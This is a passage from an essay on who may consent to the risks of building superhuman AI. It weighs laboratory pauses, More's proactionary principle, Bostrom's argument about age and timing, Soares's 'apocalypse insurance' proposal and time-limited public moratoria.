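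Some laboratory heads reached a similar conclusion. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower frontier AI development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Such statements alone are weak evidence of danger, since they are easy to make and a company might welcome rules that also slow its rivals. Pausing is better evidence because it costs money, and OpenAI did pause some of its training that year. Its pauses also show that Wood was right that stopping and rushing aren't the only options, though they don't show that a company would stay paused while a competitor caught up. Bostrom thought a leading company could safely give up some of its lead, but noted that leads were only a few months long.

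### Who may consent for everyone

The Principles defended risks that people take with their own lives, but superhuman AI exposes even those who refuse the risk. More's 2008 rules give everyone affected a say but not a veto. They also call for people to make their own trade-offs "whenever feasible", but this isn't feasible when everyone has to live with the same decision.

The best time to build superhuman AI also differs between people. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07 per cent chance of dying within a year, and an 85-year-old roughly 10 per cent. If waiting a year lowered the risk of extinction by one percentage point, the younger person would gain and the older one would be much worse off. Bostrom concluded that people who are old, sick or poor have reason to prefer an earlier date. He argued that a society which gives priority to the worst off should therefore move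 faster, though he noted that a grandfather might prefer to wait for his grandchildren's sake.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, looked for an answer that libertarians could accept. In *Apocalypse insurance and the hardline libertarian take on AI*, a discussion of his proposal, he said that risking what belongs to others without being able to cover the loss is an indirect form of theft. An insurer can't compensate people after an extinction, so AI companies would have to pay everyone in advance. One commenter estimated that they would owe about $100 billion a year, valuing the world at twenty years of its economic output and leaving out the value of human lives. The estimate used a 0.38 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse before 2100, a figure from superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions.

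Another commenter would accept a 16 per cent chance of death for $1 million, but said that with $50 million in the bank he would refuse at any price. If the companies need everyone's agreement, a single refusal could stop them. Soares conceded that he had not fully specified the scheme. Still, it shows that a libertarian can object to an AI company for risking other people's lives, without appealing to the common good.

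Waiting doesn't have everyone's consent either, since the 85-year-old never agreed to die during a pause. More's proactionary principle counts his death equally, because it weighs natural and technological risks on the same basis. But More's ban on coercion concerns what people do to one another, and a company that exposes the young to a new danger is doing something to them, while ageing is a natural process. Counting only deaths would permit sacrificing some people to save more. The person-first view rules that out if it takes the ban on coercion seriously, but the 2008 rules don't specify whether saving more lives or avoiding coercion should come first.

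AI companies are poorly placed to decide. *Knowing and acting* (Holbrook and Briggle, 2013), a discussion of the two principles, observed that how much people want to know before acting depends on their position. A company that pollutes a town's water gains from starting early and doesn't bear the full harm. People at AI companies would die in an extinction too, but the companies would get more of the profit and glory of success than anyone else.

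A public decision would be fairer, though a majority can impose a risk on a minority as easily as a company can, and neither children nor future people can vote. More's last rule suggests that any pause could have an end date, so that those who want to extend it must make their case again with the latest evidence. This would also meet Bostrom's worry about permanent bans. Yudkowsky could reply that letting the ban lapse even once could be enough for disaster.
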